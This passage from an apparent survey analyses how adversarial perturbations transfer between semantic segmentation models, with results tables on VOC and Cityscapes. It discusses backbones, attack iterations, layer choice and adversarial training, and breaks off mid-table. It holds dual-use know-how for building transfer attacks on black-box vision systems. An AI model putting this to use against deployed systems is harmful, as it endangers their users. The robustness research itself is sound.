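The choice of models affects transfer far more than the choice between PGD and SegPGD. On VOC, SegPGD images computed on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone reduce a DeepLabV3 with the same type of backbone to below 3 mIoU, but a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone stays above 36. When source and target have the same type of backbone, SegPGD keeps almost all of its advantage over PGD. Adversarially trained targets lose little mIoU on images computed on standard models, but much more on images computed on other adversarially trained models.

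### Why early attacks hardly transferred

In 2017, Xie and colleagues tested the perturbations from their DAG attack on networks other than the source. The table gives mIoU on 736 VOC images. AlexNet is an older and smaller classifier than VGG-16. The second copy of FCN-VGG was trained on a slightly larger set of images.

| Source → target | What they share | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-VGG → second copy of FCN-VGG | Backbone and head | 67.09 | 16.36 |
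| FCN-VGG → DeepLab-VGG | Backbone | 70.72 | 45.16 |
| FCN-VGG → DeepLab-ResNet101 | Neither | 76.11 | 73.98 |
| FCN-VGG → FCN-AlexNet | Head | 48.04 | 46.21 |
| FCN-AlexNet → FCN-VGG | Head | 65.49 | 64.82 |

Without a shared backbone, the attack lowered the target's score by about 2 points or less. A shared backbone helped the attack transfer even when the two networks performed different tasks. Images computed on FCN-VGG lowered the score of an object detector with a VGG backbone from 68.88 to 56.33 in mean average precision, the usual measure for detectors. Images computed on the detector lowered FCN-VGG's score from 54.87 to 43.06 mIoU on a smaller test set. Images computed on FCN-AlexNet, which performs the same task as FCN-VGG, lowered that score only to 54.08.

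These results are weak evidence about attacks at the usual budget, because DAG's perturbations were tiny: the root mean square change to a colour value was less than half a brightness level. DAG stops as soon as it has fooled the source model, which took 54 iterations on average for FCN-VGG, whereas PGD keeps going.

In 2021, Gu and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations of BIM with ε = 0.03 on an FCN with a VGG-16 backbone. The resulting images lowered the score of a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone from 79.11 to 40.32. This loss of 39 points, compared with 2 points in 2017, suggests that DAG's small perturbations explain much of the 2017 result, although the models and test images also differed.

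Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, found almost no transfer even between models with the same architecture. They trained three copies of a dilated residual network on Cityscapes, each from different initial weights. They computed images that made one copy output a picture of Hello Kitty instead of a street scene. This source model gave at least 96% of the pixels the intended label, but the attack rarely worked on the other two copies.

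This was a targeted attack, which is a much stricter test than lowering the mIoU. That may not fully explain the result, because targeted attacks did transfer between image classifiers that Xiao and colleagues trained with these architectures. But those classifiers gave small images one of ten labels, and forcing a single label is easier than producing a whole target segmentation. The researchers suggested that a perturbation may concentrate on one region, while each segmentation model uses the surrounding context differently.

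### The backbone counts for more than the head

Jia and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest comparison because their four source models combine two heads (PSPNet and DeepLabV3) with two backbones (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101). The table shows the target's mIoU on VOC, averaged over these source models.

| Target | PGD | SegPGD | SegPGD's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 3.67 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
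| Same backbone, different head | 4.84 | 2.82 | 2.02 |
| Different backbone, same head | 33.27 | 32.65 | 0.61 |
| Different backbone and head | 33.37 | 32.58 | 0.79 |

When the target's head differs from the source's, the target's mIoU under attack rises by about 1 point, while a different backbone raises it by about 30. If the backbones already differ, a different head has no further effect. The backbone has this large an effect even though ResNet-101 is essentially a ResNet-50 with more layers.

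SegPGD gained little over PGD in transfer between models with different backbones. The last column shows that when the source and target share a backbone, SegPGD's lead is as large on the target as on the source, so an attacker who knows the target's backbone can expect the stronger white-box attack to transfer better too. The lead is still only 2 points, because PGD already reduces these targets to below 6 mIoU.

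The 2021 tests by Gu and colleagues show the same pattern on Cityscapes. On images made by attacking a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone using BIM, the DeepLabV3 with the same backbone scored 5.05, while the two models with ResNet-101 backbones scored 24.18 and 25.74.

However, PSPNet and DeepLabV3 have fairly similar heads, and a very different head could matter more. The object detector with the VGG backbone suggests this, since it kept most of its score even though it shared the source's backbone. DAG's small perturbations may also have helped preserve that score, so this result doesn't show how large the effect of the head can be.

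The source model's head may also matter, whether or not it matches the target's. In three papers, DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone was a better source than PSPNet with the same backbone against both ResNet-101 targets, even though one of those targets was itself a PSPNet. Attacks made on DeepLabV3 left the targets' VOC scores lower than attacks made on PSPNet did, by 15 to 16 points in the 2021 tests, 4 to 5 points in those by Jia and colleagues, and 2 to 3 points in *FSPGD*.

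The three results are not fully independent. The clean scores in the 2021 and 2023 papers are identical to two decimals, so both groups probably used the same trained copies of the models. One unusually good copy of DeepLabV3 could explain both papers' results, but not the result in *FSPGD*, which used different copies.

### Shared design or shared weights?

Segmentation backbones are usually pretrained as image classifiers, so two models with ResNet-50 backbones may share their starting weights as well as their design. Training on segmentation changes these weights, but the two models may still compute similar features, which the same perturbation could disturb. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have different numbers of layers, so one can't simply start from the other's weights, and a comparison between them changes both the design and the weights.

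Xiao and colleagues kept the architecture the same but changed the initial weights, and transfer almost disappeared. This favours shared weights as the explanation. But their attack was targeted, so the other models may have segmented the images badly without producing the target segmentation.

Shared training images seem to matter less. Xie and colleagues trained two detectors with the same backbone design on sets of images that did not overlap. Perturbations made on the first detector still lowered the second's score from 56.03 to 25.40, and those made on the second lowered the first's from 58.70 to 30.41. If both detectors started from the same classifier, as was common practice, shared weights could again explain the transfer.

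None of these experiments separates the effect of a shared design from that of shared weights under an ordinary PGD attack. To test this directly, researchers could train two ResNet-50 classifiers from different random weights, build a PSPNet on each, and attack one to see how far the other's mIoU falls. An mIoU near 3 would mean that a shared design is enough for the attack to transfer, while one near 30 would suggest that transfer depends on shared weights. If it does, developers could make transfer attacks harder by training their own backbone instead of downloading a public one.

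### Some models are better sources than others

Attacks can transfer much more strongly from model A to model B than from B to A. He and colleagues (2023) used each of three models as the source, with 10 iterations of PGD and ε = 0.03. The table shows how much of its clean mIoU each target lost, as a share. The ResNet-50 model is a DeepLabV3 and the ResNet-101 model is a DeepLabV3+. The third model is an FCN with a VGG-16 backbone on VOC, and a DeepLabV3+ with a MobileNet backbone on Cityscapes.

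| Dataset | Source | ResNet-50 target | ResNet-101 target | Third model as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | ResNet-50 | 88% (source) | 46% | 13% |
| VOC | ResNet-101 | 53% | 87% (source) | 13% |
| VOC | VGG-16 | 74% | 62% | 95% (source) |
| Cityscapes | ResNet-50 | 99% (source) | 61% | 45% |
| Cityscapes | ResNet-101 | 73% | 98% (source) | 47% |
| Cityscapes | MobileNet | 39% | 29% | 98% (source) |

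On VOC, adversarial images made on the FCN cut the ResNet-50 model's mIoU by 74%, but images made on the ResNet-50 model cut the FCN's by only 13%. Images made on the FCN also lowered the ResNet-50 model's mIoU more than images made on the ResNet-101 model did, although the two ResNet models are much more alike. An attacker who picks the source most similar to the target may therefore miss a better one.

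Part of the FCN's success comes from larger changes to the image. With the same ε, PGD typically changed a colour value by about 3.7 levels using the FCN as the source and 2.7 levels using the ResNet-101 model. FGSM allows a fairer comparison because it changes nearly every colour value by the full ε. Under FGSM, the ResNet-50 model scored 38.11 on adversarial images made with the FCN and 49.59 on those made with the ResNet-101 model. The FCN was still the better source, but its lead fell from about 16 points to about 11.

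The 2021 tests by Gu and colleagues, which used PSPNet in place of DeepLabV3, also show the difference between the two directions. On VOC, adversarial images made on the FCN removed 62% of the mIoU of a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, and images made on that PSPNet removed 36% of the FCN's. On Cityscapes, the figures were 72% and 59%. The attack ran for 1,000 iterations on the FCN but 5 on the PSPNet, which may account for some of the difference.

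MobileNet was the weakest source in the table, even though PGD changed the images about as much as it did with the ResNet sources. MobileNet is also by far the smallest model, with 2.2 million parameters compared with 134.5 million for the FCN. Larger models may be better sources, but these networks also differ in design, so the table can't establish this.

He and colleagues also ran SegPGD, and it did worse than PGD on every target model. But it was also weaker than PGD on every source model, where other groups have found it stronger. The version He and colleagues ran may have had a fault or unsuitable settings, so their results are weak evidence against SegPGD.

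### Transformers and other distant targets

Jia and colleagues took adversarial images made on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone and tested them on models with quite different designs. The table shows their results for MI-FGSM, a version of BIM that adds past gradients to the current one. Segmenter, like SegFormer, is based on a Transformer, while BiSeNet is a convolutional network designed for speed.

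| Dataset | Target | Clean | Attacked | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 78.17 | 5.85 | 93% |
| VOC | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.11 | 29.71 | 62% |
| VOC | FCN, VGG | 69.10 | 36.88 | 47% |
| VOC | SegFormer | 77.19 | 43.61 | 44% |
| VOC | Segmenter | 78.50 | 54.53 | 31% |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 74.06 | 1.56 | 98% |
| Cityscapes | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 76.04 | 16.64 | 78% |
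| Cityscapes | BiSeNet | 75.16 | 41.39 | 45% |
| Cityscapes | SegFormer | 81.08 | 45.86 | 43% |

The Transformers resisted these images better than the ResNet models, but attention layers may not be the reason. SegFormer lost about the same share of its mIoU as two convolutional models, the FCN on VOC and BiSeNet on Cityscapes. A target that differs enough from the source seems hard to fool, whether or not it is a Transformer. Segmenter lost clearly less than the others, but a result from one trained copy isn't enough to attribute this to its design.

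The attacker's choice of method also matters less on these targets. Jia and colleagues ran six attacks on VOC, using three methods from image classification, each with and without the loss they proposed. Depending on the attack, the PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone scored between 26.35 and 35.43, while Segmenter scored only between 53.76 and 55.42.

This agrees with the tests in *FSPGD*, where PGD and CosPGD were usually within 1 point of each other when the source or target was a Transformer or the target was an FCN. SegPGD also had no reliable advantage over PGD when the source was a Transformer.

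Very large models are attractive targets for transfer attacks because computing gradients through them takes a lot of computation. He and colleagues point out that an attacker can reduce this work by using a smaller source model. One such target is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023. SAM outlines objects without naming their class, so its score depends on how the tester matches the outlines to the labelled classes. Jia and colleagues attacked it with adversarial images made on PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. They report that adding their loss to each of the three methods increased the damage, but they show this in a chart without exact scores. The result suggests that SAM is not immune to images made on a much older design, but it doesn't show how vulnerable SAM is compared with SegFormer or Segmenter.

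### Images from standard models barely hurt trained targets

Adversarial training removes most of the benefit of a shared backbone. In 2021, Gu and colleagues took adversarial images crafted on two standard models and tested them on an adversarially trained PSPNet and DeepLabV3, both with ResNet-50 backbones. The table gives VOC scores for BIM, with the standard DeepLabV3 for comparison.

| Images | Standard DeepLabV3 | Trained DeepLabV3 | Trained PSPNet |
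|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.17 | 71.42 | 73.46 |
| From standard FCN | 31.95 | 60.67 | 67.66 |
| From standard PSPNet | 6.57 | 59.48 | 65.70 |

Adversarial images made on the standard PSPNet lowered the standard DeepLabV3's score by more than 71 points, but the adversarially trained DeepLabV3's by only about 12. The adversarially trained PSPNet lost less than 8 points, even though it had the same backbone and head as the source. Against these adversarially trained targets, images from the standard PSPNet lowered scores by only 1 to 2 points more than images from the FCN, which has a different backbone.

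This resistance doesn't make the trained models safe, since 100 steps of white-box PGD left a similar PSPNet with only 13.89. Testing such a model only on adversarial images made with standard models would greatly overestimate its robustness.

### Between trained models, SegPGD is clearly ahead

Adversarial images transfer far better to adversarially trained models when the source model is adversarially trained too. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Gu and colleagues ran 100-step attacks on a PSPNet trained with 3-step PGD, then tested the images on three adversarially trained DeepLabV3 models. The table gives mIoU on VOC.

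| Model tested | PGD | SegPGD | SegPGD's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source PSPNet | 13.89 | 9.67 | 4.22 |
| DeepLabV3, trained on 3-step PGD | 15.98 | 12.38 | 3.60 |
| DeepLabV3, DDCAT | 14.87 | 11.94 | 2.93 |
| DeepLabV3, trained on 3-step SegPGD | 16.94 | 13.43 | 3.51 |

All three targets scored within 4 points of the source under each attack. SegPGD kept 69% to 85% of its white-box advantage over PGD. Its lead of about 3 to 4 points is much larger than the 0.7 points it averaged when transferring between standard models with different backbones.

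SegPGD's extra strength may have transferred here because the models shared a type of backbone, not because of adversarial training. The source and targets all used ResNet-50 by default, and SegPGD's full advantage also carried over between standard models with a shared backbone. Testing the same images on an adversarially trained DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-101 backbone would help to separate the two explanations.

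The results also cast doubt on the robustness of one target. The DeepLabV3 trained on SegPGD scored 18.24 after 100 steps of PGD on its own gradients, but 16.94 on PGD images computed on the PSPNet. An attacker with access to a model's gradients should do at least as much damage as one without it, so the white-box attack probably missed images within the budget that would have lowered the score further. The gap is small, and Gu and colleagues averaged some of their white-box results over repeated training runs, so different copies of the model could also explain it. Still, Halmosi and colleagues later used stronger attacks to reduce the scores of retrained models of this kind to almost zero.

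Adversarial images made on a similar trained model are a useful check on a white-box test. If they lower the score more than the white-box attack did, the tester should run a stronger attack before reporting the model as robust.

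## Why can a stronger attack transfer worse?

An adversarial image fools a target model only if the changes that raise the source model's loss also raise the target's. A stronger attack finds changes that raise the source's loss more, but they may raise the target's loss less. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some tested far more thoroughly than others.

### Two gradients and one perturbation

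For a small change δ to the image, a model's loss rises by roughly Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ, where g is that model's gradient. In a made-up example, an image has three colour values, the source gradient is (4, 1, 1) and the target gradient is (2, −1, −1).

| Change to the image | Rise in source loss | Rise in target loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three values by ε, as in a sign step | 6ε | 0 |
| Only the first value by ε | 4ε | 2ε |
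| In proportion to the source gradient: ε, ε/4, ε/4 | 4.5ε | 1.5ε |
| The target's own best change: ε, −ε, −ε | 2ε | 4ε |

The sign step does the most damage to the source model but none to the target, because there the changes to the second and third values cancel the effect of changing the first. Leaving those two values unchanged reduces the effect on the source by a third but increases the effect on the target from zero to 2ε. The sign step transfers worse because it changes the two values where the models disagree by as much as it changes values where they agree.

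Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out the general case. They divided the loss increase that a transferred perturbation causes on the target by the largest increase possible within the budget. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, this ratio is the cosine of the angle between the source gradient ĝ and the target gradient g:

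R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖).

This is their measure of gradient alignment. In the example it is 6/√108, or about 0.58, so a transferred attack would achieve 58% of the white-box effect. For the maximum norm, the same division gives

(sign(ĝ) · g) / Σⱼ |gⱼ|,

which is 0 in the example. This version depends only on the signs of the source gradient, weighted by the size of the target gradient. If the signs agree for colour values that make up 60% of the target gradient's total size and disagree for the other 40%, the attack achieves 20% of the white-box effect. Two models can therefore have a fairly high cosine while a sign-based attack transfers badly between them.

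Demontis and colleagues tested their theory on small classifiers, including some trained to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the source and the target on separate sets of 5,900 images, using models that ranged from linear classifiers to networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Sources whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced more successful attacks. More strongly regularized versions of a model, which learn smoother functions, were also usually better sources. The researchers attribute this to a more stable loss. If the loss changes a lot when the source is retrained on other data, the peaks of that loss probably don't coincide with the target's.

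They also found that targets with larger gradients are easier to fool. Gradient size can't explain why two attacks rank differently on the same target, because the target's gradient at the clean image is the same for both. The attacks differ in the direction of the perturbation. SegPGD and CosPGD change the loss, which changes the source gradient and some of its signs, but the new signs won't necessarily work better on another model.

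However, the first-order formula does not describe the effect of longer runs. Extra iterations matter only because the gradient changes during the attack, and only experiments can determine whether they help or harm transfer.

### Does the attack overfit its source?

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that don't hold for new data. He and colleagues apply this idea to attacks, comparing the source model to training data and the target model to test data. An adversarial image overfits when it relies on quirks of the source model.

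In 2021, Gu and colleagues tested this by varying the number of BIM iterations while keeping ε at 0.03 and α at 0.01. For comparison, they first attacked 10,000 ImageNet images using VGG and ResNet classifiers as sources, then measured the accuracy of other classifiers on the attacked images. They then did the same with segmentation models on VOC.

| Source | Task | Transfer as the number of iterations grows |
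|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Classification | Improves at first, worse again by about 100 |
| ResNet-50 | Classification | The same, with a steeper decline |
| FCN, VGG-16 backbone | Segmentation | No decline, even at 10,000 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 backbone | Segmentation | Worse after about 5 |

The usual choice of 10 or 20 iterations happened to be about right for classifiers, but no single number suits both segmentation source models. A PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone and a DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone behaved like the PSPNet in the table.

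Three steps of 0.01 can use up the budget, so after the fifth iteration the attack on PSPNet could mostly just change which values it raised and which it lowered. These later changes made the images less effective on other models. This can happen in the three-value example, although Gu and colleagues didn't compare the signs of the models' gradients.

Only the number of iterations changed, so this is good evidence that a longer attack can transfer worse. The paper's transfer scores are also somewhat optimistic for an outside attacker. Gu and colleagues used the fifth iteration for the ResNet sources because the targets' scores were lowest there, and an attacker without access to the target can't check which iteration works best.

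The reason for the decline is much less certain. Gu and colleagues point to ResNet's skip connections, which add each block's input to the output of its layers, so a signal can pass through the layers or around them. They suggest that a long attack increasingly exploits what the layers have learned, which differs from one network to another. They cite earlier work on classifiers in support, but they didn't change or remove any connections to test the idea.

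The heads of their segmentation models could also be responsible instead of the backbones, because every VGG backbone belonged to an FCN and every ResNet backbone to a PSPNet or a DeepLabV3. A result from Song and colleagues hints that the backbone matters. They ran their own attack for 1 to 50 iterations on three source models with ResNet-50 backbones, one of them an FCN, and found the best transfer at 10. But it was a different attack, and its performance levelled off after 5 iterations, so the decline after 10 may have been small.

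ResNet's skip connections also can't explain why attacks overfit to the VGG-16 classifier but not to the FCN built from VGG-16, because neither model contains ResNet's blocks. The FCN's skip connections instead add scores from earlier layers to its output. Another guess by Gu and colleagues is that attacks on PSPNet overfit quickly because averaging the loss over all pixels gives a gradient that fits the source more accurately. But the attack on the FCN also averages over all pixels, so by this reasoning it should have overfitted faster than the attack on the VGG-16 classifier, and it didn't overfit at all.

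Overfitting could explain why CosPGD transferred worse than PGD in *FSPGD*. CosPGD is the faster attack, so after 20 iterations it may have been further past the point where it transfers best. But SegPGD is also faster than PGD on the source, and it transferred slightly better than PGD in most comparisons on VOC, so speed alone doesn't explain both results. Using an FCN with a VGG-16 backbone as the source would test the overfitting explanation. Extra iterations don't hurt transfer from that model, so CosPGD should no longer transfer worse than PGD. *FSPGD* used this model only as a target.

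### One step against ten

FGSM takes a single step, so it has little opportunity to overfit to the source model. In 2023, He and colleagues compared it with 10 iterations of PGD at the same ε. PGD was far stronger on the source models, reducing mIoU to between 1 and 10, compared with between 17 and 38 for FGSM. On the target models, however, FGSM reduced mIoU more in 6 of the 12 source-target pairs. The table gives the target's mIoU for all 12 pairs. The models are named by their backbones, except for the FCN.

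| Dataset | Source → target | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | ResNet-50 → ResNet-101 | 51.34 | 42.32 |
| VOC | ResNet-101 → ResNet-50 | 49.59 | 35.64 |
| VOC | ResNet-50 → FCN | 46.28 | 56.81 |
| VOC | ResNet-101 → FCN | 47.64 | 56.73 |
| VOC | FCN → ResNet-50 | 38.11 | 19.89 |
| VOC | FCN → ResNet-101 | 46.41 | 29.81 |
| Cityscapes | ResNet-50 → ResNet-101 | 38.92 | 29.90 |
| Cityscapes | ResNet-101 → ResNet-50 | 31.03 | 20.64 |
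| Cityscapes | ResNet-50 → MobileNet | 28.34 | 39.87 |
| Cityscapes | ResNet-101 → MobileNet | 26.55 | 38.75 |
| Cityscapes | MobileNet → ResNet-50 | 33.56 | 47.43 |
| Cityscapes | MobileNet → ResNet-101 | 40.19 | 54.50 |

PGD transferred better between the two ResNet models and whenever the FCN was the source. FGSM transferred better from the ResNet models to the FCN and in every pair with MobileNet. The result for the FCN as a source agrees with the iteration study, in which more steps on that model did not reduce transfer.

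A simpler explanation for FGSM's successes, though, is that its perturbations are larger. FGSM uses nearly the whole budget of 8 levels, while PGD's typical change was only about 2.6 levels on the ResNet and MobileNet sources. To first order, a perturbation a third as large has a third of the effect, so FGSM could win on some targets even with a worse direction. Direction still matters, since random Gaussian noise lowered the mIoU by only 2.53 points in a test by Song and colleagues, who don't give the strength of the noise. The experiments by He and colleagues didn't enlarge PGD's perturbations to the size of FGSM's, which would have shown whether the extra steps or the unused budget limited PGD's transfer.

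### How wrong does a pixel need to be?

PGD keeps raising the loss on pixels that the source model already mislabels. This adds little to the attack's strength on the source, and SegPGD and CosPGD are stronger there because they avoid it. However, it may help the attack transfer to another model. A target with a slightly different decision boundary may still correctly label a pixel that the source only just mislabels, but it is more likely to mislabel the pixel too if the source is confidently wrong.

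Demontis and colleagues relied on this principle for classifiers. They looked for images that the source model misclassifies as confidently as possible, rather than for the smallest change that causes an error, because earlier work had found that high-confidence attacks transfer better.

Applied to segmentation, the principle would fit the results in *FSPGD* quite well. SegPGD gives little weight to misclassified pixels early on, but by its last steps it weights them almost as PGD does, and it transferred about as well as PGD. CosPGD gives badly misclassified pixels little weight throughout and can pull them back towards the decision boundary, and it transferred worse. DAG drops each pixel from its loss as soon as the source model misclassifies it, and its tiny perturbations hardly transferred at all between different backbones.

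This is only an inference from how the losses work. None of these experiments measured how confident the source model was on the pixels it got wrong, and CosPGD's good transfer in the tests by Song and colleagues counts against it. A fairly direct test would be to run SegPGD with λ fixed at 0, which keeps wrong pixels out of the loss, and compare its transfer with that of SegPGD on its normal schedule. If confidence matters, fixing λ at 0 should make transfer worse.

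### The layer under attack

The clearest case of a stronger attack transferring worse comes from an ablation in *FSPGD*. The paper's attack uses a feature loss, which makes the activations at one layer of the backbone differ from those for the clean image. The ablation changed only the layer where this loss was applied. The table shows mIoU on VOC with a PSPNet-ResNet50 source, with ordinary PGD for comparison.

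| Layer attacked | Source | DeepLabV3-ResNet101 | PSPNet-ResNet101 | FCN-VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 80.22 | 82.88 | 78.39 | 59.80 |
| 2_1 (early) | 11.42 | 50.89 | 50.11 | 22.95 |
| 2_3 | 5.87 | 41.42 | 45.12 | 25.22 |
| 3_2 (middle) | 3.36 | 16.84 | 22.26 | 19.81 |
| 3_5 | 3.24 | 19.83 | 26.04 | 24.03 |
| 4_1 | 2.82 | 51.89 | 52.72 | 34.52 |
| 4_2 (late) | 1.92 | 72.03 | 69.88 | 42.22 |
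| Output (PGD) | 7.72 | 59.41 | 54.73 | 45.70 |

Attacking the late layer lowered the source model's score the most, but lowered DeepLabV3-ResNet101's by only about 11 points. Attacking the middle layer lowered DeepLabV3-ResNet101's score by 66 points, although it left the source's score 1.44 points higher than the late-layer attack did. Moving the attack from layer 3_5 to layer 4_1 reduced the source's score by less than half a point, while DeepLabV3-ResNet101's score under attack rose by 32 points.

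Layer 4_2 was also the worst choice against both ResNet targets with the other three sources. With PSPNet-ResNet101 as the source, moving from layer 3_10 to layer 3_22 lowered the source's score from 3.00 to 2.93 but raised DeepLabV3-ResNet50's from 13.54 to 41.55. These gaps in transfer are far larger than those between PGD and SegPGD, and they can't be due to checkpoints or step sizes, which stayed the same.

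A natural explanation is that networks learn similar general features in their middle layers and then combine them in different ways. Disturbing the shared features would harm every model, whereas an attack on a late layer could succeed by disturbing a combination that only the source uses. *FSPGD* starts from the observation that different networks learn different features. But the ablation measures mIoU and not how similar two models' features are, so it shows the effect of the layer but not the reason for it. The size of the perturbation could also matter, because an attack on a late layer might fool the source with smaller changes to the image, and the paper doesn't report how much the images changed.

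Depth also can't be the whole reason PGD transfers poorly. PGD computes its loss at the output, beyond the last layer of the backbone, yet it transferred better to both ResNet targets than the attack on layer 4_2 did. The two losses also differ in other ways; for example, PGD's loss uses the correct labels, while the feature loss needs only the clean image.

Attacking an early layer, 2_1, lowered the FCN's score to 22.95, within about 4 points of its lowest, but left the two ResNet models above 50. This FCN may share mainly its early features with a ResNet, so the best layer to attack could depend on the target model. In image classification, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* had already proposed a way to choose the layer using only the source model.

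### Does the attack depend on image size?

Resizing an adversarial image can make it fail even on its own source model, as the 2021 test of PSPNet showed. Gu and colleagues ran the same test on an FCN and also tried multi-scale segmentation, which combines predictions made at different sizes. The table gives mIoU for adversarial images made at full size.

| Source and target | Half size | Three quarters | Full size | Multi-scale |
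|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, VGG-16 | 50.74 | 10.67 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 64.0 | 56.11 | 2.17 | 6.52 |

At half size, PSPNet scored at most about 15 points below its clean full-size score of 78.55. Some of that loss probably comes from the smaller image rather than the attack, because a half-size clean image would presumably score lower too. The FCN's adversarial images kept much more of their effect when shrunk, particularly to three-quarters size. This is another way in which the FCN was the better source, and it may be related to its better transfer, but with only two models it could also be a coincidence.

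Gu and colleagues conclude that transfer is limited because segmentation models differ in how they recognise objects of different sizes, so a perturbation that works on one design may be at the wrong scale for another. The resizing test doesn't show that this mismatch occurs between models. It shows that the perturbation is fragile, but shrinking an image also averages neighbouring pixels, which would blur a fine perturbation whatever the model. This blurring doesn't happen when two models receive the image at the same size.

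Their attack that randomly resizes the image in every iteration did transfer better, as the scale explanation predicts, but random resizing might help for another reason. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) studied a similar technique in image classification that randomly shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size. It compared the technique's effect on standard and adversarially trained source models, using 10 iterations, ε = 16/255 and four target models. The table gives the average share of ImageNet images that the targets misclassified.

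| Source | Without random resizing | With random resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 76.0% | 65.7% |

Random resizing harmed the attack from the trained source on every target, though it should have helped with both sources if a mismatch in scale were the main obstacle. Jiang and Chen measured the gradients and found that resizing shifts them by a similar amount on both kinds of source, but reduces their noise only on the standard one. Averaging away that noise would leave more of what the models have in common. The trained source's gradients contain little noise, so resizing would only add the harmful shift.

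They treat this mechanism as a possible explanation, not an established one. It also comes from classification, where the label stays the same when the image shrinks, whereas a segmentation attack has to resize the labels too. Still, it shows that an improvement from random resizing doesn't prove scale was the problem.

Scale could make all output-based attacks transfer poorly without changing which ones transfer best. It would explain why a stronger attack transfers worse only if the stronger attack depended more on fine detail. The resizing test used only BIM, so it doesn't show whether resizing weakens SegPGD or CosPGD attacks more than BIM.

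### Do the relations between objects survive?

Two of the 2025 papers attribute poor transfer to context. *FSPGD* argues that output losses treat each pixel separately and leave the relations between objects intact, so a target model can still recognise one bicycle wheel by its similarity to another. Song and colleagues make a related claim about the link between different objects, such as a rider and a motorcycle, and call this link tight coupling.

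The evidence in *FSPGD* is mainly similarity maps. Each map marks the regions of an image whose features, at an intermediate layer of the target model, resemble those of one chosen region, such as a bicycle wheel. The wheels' features stayed similar to each other in DeepLabV3-ResNet101 when the image was attacked with PGD, SegPGD or CosPGD on DeepLabV3-ResNet50, but not when it was attacked with the paper's own method. The supplement shows more examples from VOC and Cityscapes.

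These maps show that the features stayed similar, but they don't show that this similarity protected the target model. A model that segments an image correctly normally has similar features for similar objects, so the maps may only be another sign that the attack failed. They are also selected examples, with no average over the dataset.

The supplement contains a better test, which tries each of the full attack's two feature losses alone. One loss makes the attacked features differ from the clean ones, and the other makes similar objects within the attacked image differ from each other. The table shows the results with PSPNet-ResNet50 as the source.

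| Loss | Source | PSPNet-ResNet101 | DeepLabV3-ResNet101 | FCN-VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.72 | 54.73 | 59.41 | 45.70 |
| Relations between similar objects only | 4.06 | 60.96 | 61.92 | 37.09 |
| Difference from clean features only | 3.37 | 24.81 | 18.13 | 20.01 |
| Both, with changing weights | 3.40 | 22.24 | 16.88 | 19.75 |

Attacking the relations between objects directly damaged the source model more than PGD did, but it transferred less well to the ResNet targets. Among the targets, only the FCN's score fell further than under PGD. This suggests that intact relations aren't the main obstacle to transfer. They do seem to matter a little, since adding the relation loss to the plain feature loss lowered the targets' scores by a further 0.3 to 2.6 points. But most of the improvement over PGD comes from the feature loss, which ignores relations between objects. *FSPGD* attributes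 the weak result for relations alone to the missing comparison with the clean features. That may be right, but it also means that disturbing relations isn't enough to fool another model.

Song and colleagues tested the role of context by removing the background from images and measuring how much their attack lowered the mIoU after each iteration. The drop was clearly larger without the background on both datasets, which they take as confirmation that context protects the model. However, an object on an empty background is an unusual image, and a model may be easier to fool on unusual images for reasons other than the missing context. They also ran this test with their own attack, not with SegPGD or CosPGD.

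The source model also uses context, yet PGD reduces its mIoU to almost zero, so context can't simply cancel the perturbation. Context could explain a failure to transfer only if the target uses it differently from the source, as Xiao and colleagues suggested in 2018.

Song and colleagues' other claim, that perturbations depend too much on the features the source attends to, comes closer to this. They call this feature fixation and support it with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to produce a heat map of the regions that most influence a prediction. On the same images, the heat maps of an FCN, a PSPNet and two DeepLab models highlight different regions, and their attack makes the maps look more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is again a few selected images. If it is right, attacks should transfer better on images where the source's and target's heat maps overlap more, which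 could be checked over a whole test set.

### The missing measurement

Jiang and Chen sort the evidence for their claims into results that measure the thing claimed, results that other explanations would also predict, and assumptions. They count their measurements of gradient alignment at the clean image as results that other explanations would also predict. By the same standard, the iteration study and the layer ablation are direct tests, and they show that transfer can get worse with more iterations on some source models and with a loss on a later layer. Skip connections, confidence on wrong pixels, mismatched scales and intact context are proposed explanations that fit some of the results.

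None of the segmentation experiments above measured how well the source's and target's gradients agree during an attack. A researcher with both models could do this by running one extra backward pass through the target at each iteration of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, then calculating what share of the target's gradient has the same sign as the attack's next step. If CosPGD agrees less with the target than PGD does from the first steps, its loss is the likely cause. If the two start with similar agreement and CosPGD falls behind only after several iterations, overfitting is the better explanation.

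## Can an attack be strong on the source and still transfer?

Yes. *FSPGD* (2025) introduced an attack of the same name that did more damage than PGD to every source and target model in its VOC tests. It is one of several attacks that modify PGD to transfer better. The table gives mIoU for four of them with the same source and ε. NI, DI and TI were first developed for image classification.

| Attack | Source: PSPNet-ResNet50 | Target: DeepLabV3-ResNet101 | Target: FCN-VGG16 |
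|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 80.22 | 82.88 | 59.80 |
| PGD | 7.72 | 59.41 | 45.70 |
| NI (Nesterov steps) | 7.71 | 38.52 | 32.94 |
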